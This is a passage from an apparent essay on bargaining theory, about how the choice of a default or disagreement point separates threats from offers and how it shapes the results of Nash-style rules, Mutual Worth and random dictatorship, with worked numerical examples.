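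In the holiday example, the default is home, and Alice would choose the mountains if she controlled Bob. The scores are the same as under Dhillon and Mertens's method, and the mountains win by 1.5 to 1.33. If Bob can make home worth −3 to Alice, and we use that as the default, she would give up more to control him. Each unit of her utility therefore counts for less, the coast wins, and Bob's payoff rises from 2 to 4. If the default stays at (0, 0) whatever Bob threatens, he gains nothing from the threat, but then the choice of default provides all the protection.

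Armstrong writes that the default most clearly separates a threat from an offer, because a credible threat makes the default worse and a credible offer improves it. He assumes the default is already settled.

Wei Dai pointed out another problem in the comments. If Alice and Carol both value resources linearly, whoever brings slightly more gets everything. If Alice brings 1.01 units and Carol brings 1, Carol has slightly more to gain from controlling Alice than Alice has from controlling Carol. Carol's utility therefore counts for slightly less, and the weighted sum is largest when Alice has everything. Another commenter noticed that Alice would then refuse a gift to both of them if it put Carol ahead.

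The solution can therefore leave a player worse off than walking away would. Armstrong accepts this because he expects a player who knows nothing about its future partners to gain more from the deals that favour it than it loses from the others. Wei Dai replied that Alice may know enough to expect a loss. If she is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing, she stands to lose everything or gain a little.

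Armstrong suggested replacing the default with what a player would get if somebody with exactly the opposite preferences controlled the other player's decisions. This sets the zero at the player's maximin value. Bob's ability to spoil Alice's time at home lowers her maximin value to −3, so he gets the coast without having to threaten her. Armstrong posted a version without a default point on 31 July 2013, titled *Mutual Worth without default point (but with potential threats)*.

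Having an outsider choose the default doesn't make the rules safe either. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows how a player who knows everybody's preferences can force almost any outcome that improves on the default. The player claims to dislike every other outcome so much that none of them counts as an improvement. If Bob claimed that the mountains were worth −4 to him, Nash's rule would send the pair to the coast for certain. The trick also works against Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and Mutual Worth. If both players use it, they usually end up at the default.

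### What would have happened, or what should have

Philosophers have also argued about whether a default separates threats from offers. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. He called it a threat if refusing would leave you worse off than that, and an offer if accepting would leave you better off.

The difficulty is that "expected" can mean either what we predict or what morality requires. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning one day says he will skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what would otherwise have happened, but a threat compared with what should have happened. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient of the proposal prefers, which makes this a threat.

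The earlier informal test, which imagines that the victim can't hear, uses the predicted baseline. The slave owner would have beaten the slave anyway, so he passes the test, as Bob did when he played the drums because he enjoyed it. Many people will accept this result for the drums but not for the beatings, and the difference doesn't come from the predictions.

Later writers disagreed about the moral baseline. Alan Wertheimer defended it in his 1987 book *Coercion*. David Zimmerman had argued in 1981 for an account without moral content, in which a proposal is coercive if the recipient would much rather be in some other feasible situation and the proposer actively keeps them out of it. One reason to want such an account is that we often call an act wrong because it is coercive. If we have to know what is wrong before we can tell what is coercive, that explanation is circular.

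Alice keeps Bob out of a situation he would prefer both when she blocks his road with a log and when she locks up her gold, and the payoffs are identical in the two cases. An account like Zimmerman's seems to count both as coercive. A moral baseline can separate them, but only because it includes the judgment that the gold belongs to Alice and the road doesn't. A bargaining rule that used this baseline would therefore need part of the answer it was supposed to provide.

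Doing nothing may not be a neutral default. *better difference making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that comparing every option with one default privileges that default. If the default is inaction, the comparison treats acts and omissions as morally different, a distinction that people who judge actions only by their consequences usually reject. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous in a way that matters to Bob the baker, since it could mean keeping his bread or leaving it on the counter where Alice can take it.

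Axioms don't remove the choice of baseline. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that Nash derived his variable threats from a set of axioms as well as from a game.

There is a good case that choosing a baseline is partly a moral decision. Using the walk-away payoffs as they stand favours whoever can do more harm, and correcting them requires deciding who was entitled to what. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this in their setting, where the bargainers are moral theories that one person finds plausible. They say that no fact determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so the task is to select a disagreement point that makes the whole approach give satisfactory advice.

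### Tossing a coin instead

The best reply is that random dictatorship, where a fair coin decides whose favourite outcome happens, only requires knowing each player's favourite. We don't have to compare utilities or decide what counts as a threat, and outcomes that nobody likes best can't affect the result. Every ROSE point also gives both players at least what they would expect from the coin toss.

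Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with only two options, the toss (random dictatorship) gives exactly the same point as Nash's rule when the disagreement point combines each side's worse option. The toss is also hard to improve on if we want people to be honest. Lederer (2025) studied lottery rules that never pick an outcome everybody could improve on and that resist certain kinds of strategic lying. When voters are nearly indifferent between their two favourites, no such rule can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

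But the toss still needs a rule on whether a player can walk away. Take the destination worth 6.1 to Alice and −50 to Bob. If he can't refuse, he expects −23 from the toss. If he can refuse and stay home for 0, Alice's best choice is a lottery that almost always sends them to the mountains and leaves him with an expected payoff of exactly 0. She gains 0.004 compared with the mountains, while his average payoff from the toss falls from 3 to 2. So a tiny preference of Alice's can greatly reduce Bob's payoff, and the toss gives him no way to pay her to choose otherwise.

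A related problem is that the random-dictator point is not well defined if someone has two favourites and someone else cares which is chosen, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note in passing. Bob's free device creates such a tie in the field example, so if he wins the toss, Alice could get either 0 or −200.

Letting the loser choose among the winner's favourite outcomes can fix this. Economists call the method random serial dictatorship. Alice would then choose not to have the button pressed. But if Bob gets a cent's worth of pleasure from pressing it, there is no tie to break, and she loses 200.

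Duplicated players are harder to deal with. Suppose Bob's twin, who has the same tastes, joins the holiday. If each person has an equal chance of choosing, the coast wins two times out of three, and Alice's average payoff falls from 4 to 3.33. That may be fair to the twin, but it is less obviously fair if the players are companies and one has split itself into ten subsidiaries to get ten chances.

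The problem has a natural solution for moral theories, because each theory is weighted by how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Splitting a theory into two copies splits its weight, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the weighted version of Nash's rule then gives the same answer as before. Splitting a theory doesn't change the result of the toss either, if the toss's probabilities are the weights. But Alice and Bob have no such weights, so somebody has to decide who counts as one player and whether all players count equally.

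Armstrong's slug example shows how much depends on such decisions. If neither side can walk away, the slug has an even chance of deciding what the whole galaxy produces. If the republic can leave with everything it owns, the slug can demand almost nothing even if it wins the coin toss. The coin toss is fair in both cases, but the result depends on whether the resources belong to the republic.

The same question came up in a discussion of "deep democracy", the idea that powerful AI systems should act on a compromise among many people's values instead of on one set of them. Someone who had worked on dividing a budget among different worldviews explained that the group first gave each worldview its own slice to spend as it liked, which is much like a random dictatorship over each dollar. Some projects often suited one worldview especially well, so every worldview preferred its own slice to any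 compromise. For example, two worldviews might each get 40 cents of value per dollar from a shared project, but 50 cents if they split the money and each spent its half on something it valued at a full dollar per dollar. When the group used a neutral zero as the default, compromises appeared, but many of the worldviews would have preferred their own slices.

The same person gave an example of how changing the default can reverse a decision. One worldview gives weight to suffering everywhere, while the other gives weight mostly to what happens locally. Compared with the present course of events, option A is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. Nash's rule picks B, by 24 to 20. Suppose the default is instead the worst possible outcome, which the first worldview rates as 10,000 worse than the present and the second as only 2 worse. Option A is then worth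 10,002 and 12, and option B 10,004 and 8, so Nash's rule picks A, by about 120,000 to 80,000. The first worldview's preferred option loses because that worldview rates the worst outcome as so much worse, even though neither option would bring that outcome about.
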